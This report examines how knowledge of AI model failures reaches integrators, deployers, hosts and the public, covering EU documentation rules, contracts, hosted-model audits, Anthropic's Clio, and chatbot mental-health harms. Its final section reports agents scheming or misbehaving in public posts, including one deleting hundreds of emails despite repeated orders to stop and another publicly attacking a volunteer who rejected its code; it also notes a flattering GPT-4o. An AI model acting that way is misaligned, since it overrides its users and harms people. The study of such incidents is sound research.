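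An integrator that read only the documentation for customers would probably not learn of the fault. According to Wan and colleagues, developers' documentation for deployers may describe a model's inputs and outputs but leaves the rest of the model a black box. From such a guide, the integrator might learn that the model can invent facts, but would not learn that this model had picked up specific invented facts from its predecessor.

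The omission matters most for rare faults. An integrator is unlikely to find these by testing its own product, so a sentence in a system card might be its only warning.

Even a diligent integrator may struggle to find the right document. Hong and colleagues traced the models and datasets that went into 15 families of models, recording 2,778 dependencies by hand, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. They found the documentation scattered over many places or missing. The problem is simpler for customers of finished products such as HubSpot's Breeze, which uses only OpenAI models. But Breeze selects among those models automatically, so a customer may not know which system card applies to its agent.

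### What EU law requires developers to hand over

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

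Most items in the annex have little to do with behaviour:

| Item in Annex XII | Does it concern the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and the kinds of AI system the model suits | Partly: what the model is for, but not how it fails |
| Acceptable use policies | No: they govern the customer's conduct |
| Release date and methods of distribution | No |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | Indirectly, if the model can operate other programs |
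| Versions of related software | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | No |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | No |
| Licence | No |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | Possibly, if the instructions include warnings |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Indirectly: a hospital can tell when a long note will not fit |
| Type, origin and curation of training, testing and validation data | Indirectly: gaps in the data may suggest weaknesses |

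None of these items is a failure rate or a test result. The Act requires developers to document their evaluation results, but under Article 53(1)(a) they provide that documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Methods for detecting bias in the training data are likewise listed in Annex XI, which covers information for authorities, not in Annex XII.

An integrator that wants to know about failures therefore has to argue that the word "limitations" covers them. Article 13 of the Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to tell deployers how accurate those systems are and which foreseeable circumstances could make them dangerous. An integrator may be unable to do this properly without knowing how the underlying model fails, and Article 53 requires documentation that enables it to meet its duties. A developer could reply that accuracy depends on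 the finished system, which the integrator has to test anyway. Both arguments are plausible, and a court or the AI Office would have to decide between them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, includes a Model Documentation Form. Each entry is marked as being for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. The form follows the annexes closely, with entries for the model's properties, distribution, intended uses, technical requirements and data, but none for known failures or how often they occur. Signatories also promise to answer integrators' requests for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This promise may be more useful than the form for learning about behavioural hazards, but integrators have to know what to ask.

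Wan and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer as full signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed, although the Act still applies to models they offer in the EU. Developers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

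Neither transparency index can check compliance, because both cover public information and developers can give these documents to integrators privately. Signatories of the code scored about 11 points higher than other companies, but Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, doubt that it had affected the scores yet. The EU could not impose penalties before August 2026, so there has been little time for formal findings.

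Developers also have no such duty to many deployers. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot isn't an integrator, so it cannot demand the developer's documentation under Article 53 and depends on what the chatbot's seller passes on.

### Who bears the risk under the contract

A developer that won't describe a fault could still promise to pay for the damage. The theory of disclosure suggests that customers could infer something about the model's quality from such a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) looked for such promises in the terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI had in October 2023 and found none. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, was arguing at the time that the AI Act should impose duties on developers as well as on companies further down the supply chain.

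All five developers supplied their services "as is", so customers accepted any faults, including those nobody could see at the time. All five also disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most types of damage. OpenAI's exclusion applied even if someone had told the company such damage was possible. In its table, the institute lists four developers that capped their liability at the price the customer had paid or at $200 or less, but in its text it attributes a cap to all five.

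Some terms also made the customer pay the developer's costs. Four developers required this if the customer's use of the model broke the terms and led to a claim. Anthropic went furthest and required businesses that used its API to cover essentially any claim related to that use, even if they had followed the terms. The Future of Life Institute expected small companies to have too little bargaining power to change such clauses.

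These findings are three years old, and some terms changed soon afterward. By early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models generate, so the 2023 comparison is a poor guide to who would pay for a copyright claim in 2026. The new promises cover infringement, not accuracy, so they don't help a hospital whose chatbot invents a potassium level. The hospital would have to look at the warranty and liability clauses in its own contract, which a large customer may have been able to negotiate.

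Such clauses are common in software contracts, so they don't show that a developer is hiding anything. But when every developer disclaims accuracy, a customer can't use the terms to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one.

### What integrators report

Published documents help only if integrators use them. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on existing models, such as those shared on Hugging Face. They interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each and surveyed 86. Survey respondents rated how important various kinds of AI failure are, how often they take particular precautions, and how much they agree that certain things make prevention difficult. The researchers then compared the practitioners' concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and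 near-harms.

The practitioners were generally well aware that AI components can leak data, behave unpredictably or invite misuse. Their precautions were much less consistent, and often inadequate early in a project, when they prepared the work and selected a model. A system card would be most useful at that stage, because switching models later is more expensive.

They named a lack of guidance from policy and regulation as their main difficulty, one that affected every stage of development. They also mentioned poor documentation, gaps in their own knowledge and the absence of standard benchmarks. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers improve their documentation and that researchers and policymakers produce a practical checklist. The complaint about documentation fits the results of the transparency indices, but it doesn't show that better documents would lead to better choices, because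 integrators short of time might not read those either.

With 86 respondents, any percentage has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, even if the respondents were a random sample of all integrators. People also tend to describe their own work favourably. A more basic problem is that nobody can report a failure they have never heard of, so respondents who call themselves well aware of the risks may not know about those a developer hasn't disclosed. Comparing their answers with recorded incidents reduces this problem, but the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

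Gao and colleagues also left out strictly safety-critical fields, where heavier engineering rules already apply, so their results may not hold for hospitals. Larger surveys of deployers exist, but they often measure adoption rather than whether deployers know how their systems fail. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in mid-2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with AI agents.

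### A translator for emergency messages

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) shows in more detail what one deployer, a 911 emergency centre in Ohio, was told. The researchers visited the centre, which serves a city of 900,000 people. It had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages, which software translates into English for the dispatcher. A software company supplied the system and advertised that it used Microsoft's Azure cloud service for the translation. Microsoft was thus the host and the software company the integrator.

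The staff in charge of the system had received no evaluation data from the software company. They said Microsoft provided no access to the model or its training data. The company's representative said the system was meant to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. No human translator checked the messages, either at the time or afterwards. Despite repeated attempts, Court and colleagues could not establish for certain what kind of model the service used.

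Two colleagues from a local organisation for refugees and immigrants tried the system in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The system was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use for text messages. For Nepali it recognised only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. One of the testers wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

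Finding these problems did not require advanced testing. Somebody at Microsoft or the software company presumably knew which scripts the system accepted, and the refugee organisation knew how its clients write. The centre knew neither when it introduced the service. The refugee organisation had to ask the centre even for the list of the 55 languages, because no press coverage had included it.

It is less clear whether anyone withheld information. The software company may have had accuracy figures for each language and not passed them on, or it may never have measured accuracy by language. In the second case, the centre's problem was that neither it nor its supplier knew enough, rather than that the supplier knew more. Court and colleagues don't settle this. They also tested just two languages at one centre and didn't calculate an error rate, so their account can't show how common such gaps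 are among deployers.

The centre might take a long time to discover the faults from its own experience. In 2024 it used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls, and messages in any one language are likely to be rarer still. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but typically can't read the original. The sender could spot a mistake, but the system doesn't show them the translation, the detected language, or any notice that a machine is translating.

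## Compute suppliers and hosts: what they can observe and what tests of hosted models find

The Ohio emergency centre's messages passed through Microsoft's machines, although the centre had bought its system from another company. Many deployers similarly rely on computers owned by a company that did not sell them the product. How much that company can learn about a model's failures depends on whether it only rents out machines or also runs the model.

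### What a compute supplier can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed compute suppliers and reviewed their privacy policies to establish what the suppliers know about their customers.

| Information | Examples | Does the supplier have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who rents the machines |
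| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and it is very hard to falsify | How much computing the customer could have done |
| Data on groups of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the customer is probably training or running a model |
| Data on single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some suppliers | The same, in more detail |
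| Content of the work | Code, data, model settings | Normally no | Which model is running and on what |

Prompts and answers belong in the last row. If a hospital rents chips to run an open-weight model, the supplier can see that use doubles on Monday mornings, but not that the model invents potassium levels, because a false value takes as much computing as a true one. The customer's intentions are just as hard to see, since a hospital's billing letters and a fraudster's imitations of them would look alike in the power data.

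Suppliers can distinguish broad kinds of work fairly well. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. They warn that accuracy may be lower in practice, because researchers ran most of the jobs in such experiments themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Customers can also split their work between suppliers or disguise it, though disguising it usually makes it less efficient.

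### Suppliers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues argue that suppliers should keep records of who used how much computing and when, and give them to regulators where the law requires it. Suppliers already collect most of this information for billing. The records would help governments follow AI development and connect accounts to real companies. After an incident, they could help investigators find out who was responsible.

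The last use matters most for harm by deployed models. If an AI agent attacked a company from rented machines, the supplier's records might identify the customer even if the customer had kept no logs. The records would not show why the agent attacked, because that requires seeing its prompts and actions. The proposal also focuses on the most powerful models and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, so it doesn't cover most hosts.

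The main objection is privacy. Even technical statistics might expose details of a customer's data, and governments can demand whatever a supplier stores. In 2022, the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers who fear such orders might leave US suppliers. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This answer is reasonable for records of training runs, but not for a hospital's chatbot, where the useful evidence is patients' conversations.

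A supplier may also have little reason to expose its customer. Some developers own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to a supplier, as Anthropic does with Amazon. Heim and colleagues expect unusually strong incentives to report falsely in these cases and recommend more outside scrutiny.

The proposal built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for suppliers to check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The US Department of Commerce proposed rules for this in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized them. Since then, contracts have led hosts to keep some records. For example, AWS temporarily stores traffic to Claude Fable 5.

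### How to test a hosted model

A host handles the prompts and answers, but its customers can't see what it does to the model. It might *quantize* the model, which means storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money. It might also fine-tune the model, add a hidden watermark to its answers or configure it wrongly, and the customer would see the same model name in every case.

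Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that doesn't need the host's cooperation:

1. Choose a set of prompts, ideally similar to those in the intended use.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the host and from a reference copy, such as the published weights on the tester's own machine, with the same settings.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
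4. Draw two sets of answers from the reference copy alone and measure the distance between them. Repeat this many times to find out how much distance chance produces.
5. Flag the host if its distance is larger than nearly all of those chance distances.

The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For a single prompt it is:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

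*P* is the reference copy and *Q* is the host's model. *y* and *y*′ are two independent answers from *P*, *z* and *z*′ are two from *Q*, and E is the average over all such pairs. *k* measures how similar two answers are. The version of *k* that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). The MMD is zero if the host's model gives every answer as often as the reference copy does. It grows as answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

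Suppose a clinic's prompt asks whether a patient's message is "urgent" or "routine". The reference copy answers "urgent" 80% of the time and the host's model 60%. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two host answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A reference answer and a host answer match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

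Many benchmarks would miss this difference because they record only a model's most likely answer, which is "urgent" in both cases. A small sample could miss it too. If the answers fall in exactly these proportions, the estimated MMD is −0.009 with ten answers from each source (estimates can fall slightly below zero) and 0.07 with 100.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or watermarking, 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting mild quantization, from 32 bits per number to 16. It almost always detected when a completely different model had replaced the original, but it missed about a quarter of the swaps between closely related Llama models.

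### What the tests found

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 services from nine hosts, each offering some or all of four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They flagged 11 services, including all of Perplexity's. They counted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful copies, so mild quantization alone should not have caused a flag. Only two hosts, Fireworks AI and Together AI, had disclosed alterations that could affect the answers. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this role in the paper and say the company didn't learn of the work before publication.

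A flagged model differs from the reference but is not necessarily worse. For instance, Perplexity's version of one Llama model gave less varied answers, which some customers might prefer. Its distance from the reference was still about as large as the distance between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On programming tasks, larger distances were moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy.

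Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an integrator could repeat it before relying on a host. If a host fails the audit, the developer's system card may not describe the model the integrator is paying for. But a pass is weak evidence about rare failures, because 250 answers are too few to show whether a host's settings had raised the rate of invented laboratory values from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

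The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the four tested and hosts may have changed their software many times. Later research has also found ways around such tests. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on a model's text can fail when a host quantizes the model or sends only some requests to a cheaper one. They also evaluated secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer, but this requires the host's cooperation.

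*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer those models. It identifies 17 of these services and reports finding their addresses in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

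The researchers tested three popular services in detail. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly, while the shadow APIs that claimed to offer the same model answered about 37% correctly. They also used *fingerprinting*, which involves sending specially written prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed this check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model.

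A failed check doesn't prove that a reseller substituted another model, because fingerprinting is probabilistic and technical faults can also change answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model. Their results cover three services and exclude Microsoft's Azure and other documented channels, so the failure rate isn't evidence about ordinary cloud companies.

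Shadow APIs also leave the developer with less information. A reseller uses its own account, so even if it forwards every request, the developer sees one large customer instead of the reseller's individual users. If the reseller substitutes another model, the developer receives none of the requests, and users may blame it for failures of a model it didn't build. Safety researchers who test through shadow APIs can make the same mistake. Harmfulness scores on the shadow APIs ranged from below those of the official models to almost twice as high.

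### When the model behind a name changes

Customers of the developer's own service can also find that a model no longer behaves as it did when they tested it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

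The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this, pointing out that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the score could fall sharply without any loss of mathematical ability. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its programs, and the test counted these programs as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

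Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% in the June version, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less responsive to instructions to reason step by step. The criticism was right about the original test, but the model's behaviour had changed. Such a change could cause harm even without any loss of ability, since an integrator whose software ran GPT-4's programs automatically would have had a broken product in June.

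Customers can now protect themselves to some extent. Developers commonly offer dated versions of a model alongside a general name that always points to the latest one. They also publish change logs and announce retirements. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models.

Such notices give customers a date for moving to another version but usually don't list which failures will appear or disappear, so integrators have to repeat their own tests. Even a dated version may behave differently over time, because the developer can change the software that runs the model without changing the weights. Faults in this software made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

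### When hosts break an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can lack information about how it fails, because it doesn't control how others run the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had this problem with Kimi K2, a model that companies often use for agents. To look up a patient's record, for example, an agent has to write a request with the tool's name and the patient's number in a fixed format. If a field is missing, the hospital's database rejects the request.

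Moonshot found that Kimi K2 called tools much less reliably at some hosts than on Moonshot's own service. In September 2025 it published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that sends the same requests to its own service and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool and whether those calls follow the required format. Moonshot's published results for each host show that some returned many malformed tool calls, while its own service returned none.

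The weights were the same, so Moonshot looked for causes in how hosts ran them. It advised hosts to update their software, label earlier tool requests in the form the model expects, and force new requests into the required format. A customer using a single host would probably have blamed the model. Moonshot could recognise the problem because it knew how the model behaved when configured correctly and could compare several hosts.

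Publishing the results gives hosts a commercial reason to fix their settings, and customers can run the test themselves. However, a host could adjust its service to do well on a public test. The test also covers only tool use, so a host might still pass if its settings made Kimi K2 invent more laboratory values.

### Explanations and warnings along the chain

When several companies' models contribute to one decision, each company may know only how its own model works. *AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins and colleagues, examines how this affects explanations, using the example of a hiring tool that relies on one company's model to read CVs and another's to assess the candidate. An employer may have to explain a rejection, but it can't inspect the other companies' models, so it has to combine their explanations with its own.

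Each explanation in the study estimates how small changes in the input would alter a model's output. If one model adds 2 skill points for an extra year of experience, and the next adds 3 suitability points for each skill point, the effects are multiplied in the combined explanation, giving 6 suitability points for the extra year. Every estimate contains some error, because an exact calculation would take too many queries, and the errors can build up as companies combine their explanations. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

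They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 decisions both by combining the individual models' explanations and by examining the whole system at once. The two explanations agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Applicants who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection than those who followed the whole-system explanation.

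The simulation doesn't show how large the effect is in real products, whose models are far bigger. A company could reduce the error by querying its suppliers' models many more times, but Hopkins and colleagues expect this to raise costs by orders of magnitude. A simple warning, such as "this model invents potassium levels", doesn't degrade in the same mathematical way, but it can still fail to reach the people who need it.

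*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides some evidence of this for security defects, such as model files that can run an attacker's code when opened. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, mentioned in at least one project. The most frequently mentioned was a test model, and a mention doesn't prove that anyone loads the file or that an attacker could exploit it.

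The warnings appear on the page where a model is published, but nothing alerts programmers whose software already uses the model. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 projects. Others had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, and only four of these had switched to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues looked at a single point in time, so their study shows that models with known defects remain in use downstream, but not for how long.

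## Evidence from usage records, inside and outside the developers

A developer that runs its own service can look for failures in the conversations it stores. ChatGPT and Claude receive millions of messages a day, so staff can read only a tiny share of them, and many contain private or distressing material. Developers therefore have AI models do most of the reading. Outsiders must rely on what patients tell their doctors, what users post online and what reporters write.

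### How Clio works

Anthropic's system for this is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts the answers into clusters.
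3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
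6. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, which staff can browse.

Clio might group thousands of conversations in which people paste in their blood tests into a single cluster titled "Explain laboratory results". Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

Anthropic skips the size thresholds and the privacy check in safety investigations, and a small group of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

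### What Clio finds and misses

Clio is good at finding coordinated abuse. In one case, it grouped together conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff used the cluster to find a network of automated accounts, which they banned. Clio also helped them find people reselling access to Claude.

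Anthropic has used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The filters often flagged harmless requests, such as advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

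Most of these findings concern misuse by users. Behavioural hazards are harder to find this way, because Clio usually groups conversations by what the user asked for. A summary with an invented potassium level would be in the same cluster as a correct one. Staff could have the model answer a different question in the first step, such as whether Claude contradicted the patient's documents, but they would have to suspect the fault already.

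Later work at Anthropic examined Claude's side of the conversation more closely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a developer that relied on complaints would probably miss many of them. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, also uses Clio, but it sorts conversations by type of work and provides little evidence about failures.

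Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour. If a model invents a laboratory value once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about ten cases. Even if all ten fell into one cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove it. Clio also can't prove that a behaviour is absent or observe what people do after a conversation.

### Early warnings about chatbots and mental health

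Psychiatrists, users and reporters raised the possibility that chatbots worsen delusions before any developer published figures on it. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesized that realistic conversations with a chatbot could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use. He had no count of patients.

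Reports of actual cases multiplied in 2025, the same year OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. One report concerned Allan Brooks, 47, who developed delusional beliefs during long conversations with ChatGPT. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later published a lengthy analysis of the episode. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life.

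On 15 August 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times accused the big technology companies of failing to monitor harm to psychiatric patients carefully or report it openly. By 26 August, the publication had reported that OpenAI had acknowledged failures to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency and had promised better tools for detecting distress. In October, clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times said they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms and had instead searched academic databases and news reports for cases.

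By then outsiders had many cases but did not know how common they were. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and in any given week some of them would have become psychotic or suicidal even if they had not used it. Outsiders could not tell from the cases how many people were at risk, or whether a new version of the model had made things better or worse.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI published an estimate on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society did for the first two rows.

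| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

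The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so their sum would overstate the number of people.

To produce such figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each condition and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It did not say how many conversations it examined or how often its detection system was wrong.

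When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose only 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users would flag 0.068% of all users, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives, but doesn't say whether it corrected the estimate for them. The system could also miss cases. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, some users drift into delusions over days or weeks, and less obvious harm can develop even when no message looks unsafe.

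According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler objected that OpenAI had given no comparison with earlier months. Without one, the public can't tell whether the problem had grown or whether it coincided with a particular model. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its guides and tools would change.

An even larger gap is that the estimate describes users, not failures of the model. A person who shows signs of mania may receive a good answer. OpenAI said that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in mental-health conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. To calculate this, it must have estimated the rate of these responses before and after the update, but it published neither rate. It reported that the new model met OpenAI's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on mental health, compared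 with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A different panel, or the same panel with stricter instructions, might have produced a noticeably different failure rate.

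### Rates from patient records

Outsiders can calculate a rate if they have a defined group of people to study. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, from December 2022 to April 2026, for words related to AI. The researchers read the matching notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013% of the 215,712. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The notes named ChatGPT in 15 cases.

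Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University also searched the records of Danish patients with mental illness (about 54,000, according to Futurism) for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. In 38 patients they saw potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of such notes rose over time, but doctors may also have begun to ask about chatbots more often.

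Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI counted messages, and users in a single week. The Danish result works out at 0.07% of patients, the same as OpenAI's share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, but it also covers other kinds of harm. None of these figures can be used to confirm another, because they measure different things in different groups.

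Patient records contain diagnoses and the course of an illness, information that developers usually don't have. But the records omit people who never see a psychiatrist, and they don't show chatbot use when doctors didn't ask about it or didn't write down the answer.

Neither source establishes whether the chatbot caused the harm. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey, found that people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI several times a day. Frequent use might worsen their symptoms, or their symptoms might lead them to use AI more. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the suspicion that this model was unusually harmful. But the number of chatbot users also grew in that period, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge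 that their study design can't establish a cause.

### Tests with invented users

OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, published in October 2026, put the average at under 15 minutes a day, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Less than 2% of teenage users spent more than three hours on it without a break. Outsiders can also collect evidence by posing as users. On the day OpenAI's report came out, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen accounts it had created to test the teen version. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted the linked parent account late or not at all.

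OpenAI replied that it can take hours to link a parent's account and activate alerts, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing how often alerts reach the parents of real users in time, which average minutes of use don't measure.

Researchers can also use invented conversations to compare models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o. Giving both versions the same conversation can isolate a change in the model, but it doesn't show how many real people have conversations like it.

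### Transcripts posted online

Outsiders can study a wider range of failures by searching what users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also counted behaviour that met only half of the definition, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

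The researchers collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including text in screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

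| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with a score of 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a widely used software library, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. The second incident was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility.

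Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so general interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that more people may have been using agents, or posting better evidence. The number of AI conversations the posts came from is unknown, so the study can't show whether agents had become more likely to misbehave.

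A case enters the study only if a user notices it, finds it worth posting and is free to post it. People on X are more likely than most people to work in technology, which favours stories about coding agents. A hospital can't post a patient's conversation, and a patient who believes an invented potassium level doesn't know there is an error to report. Successful deception goes unreported unless somebody discovers it later. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

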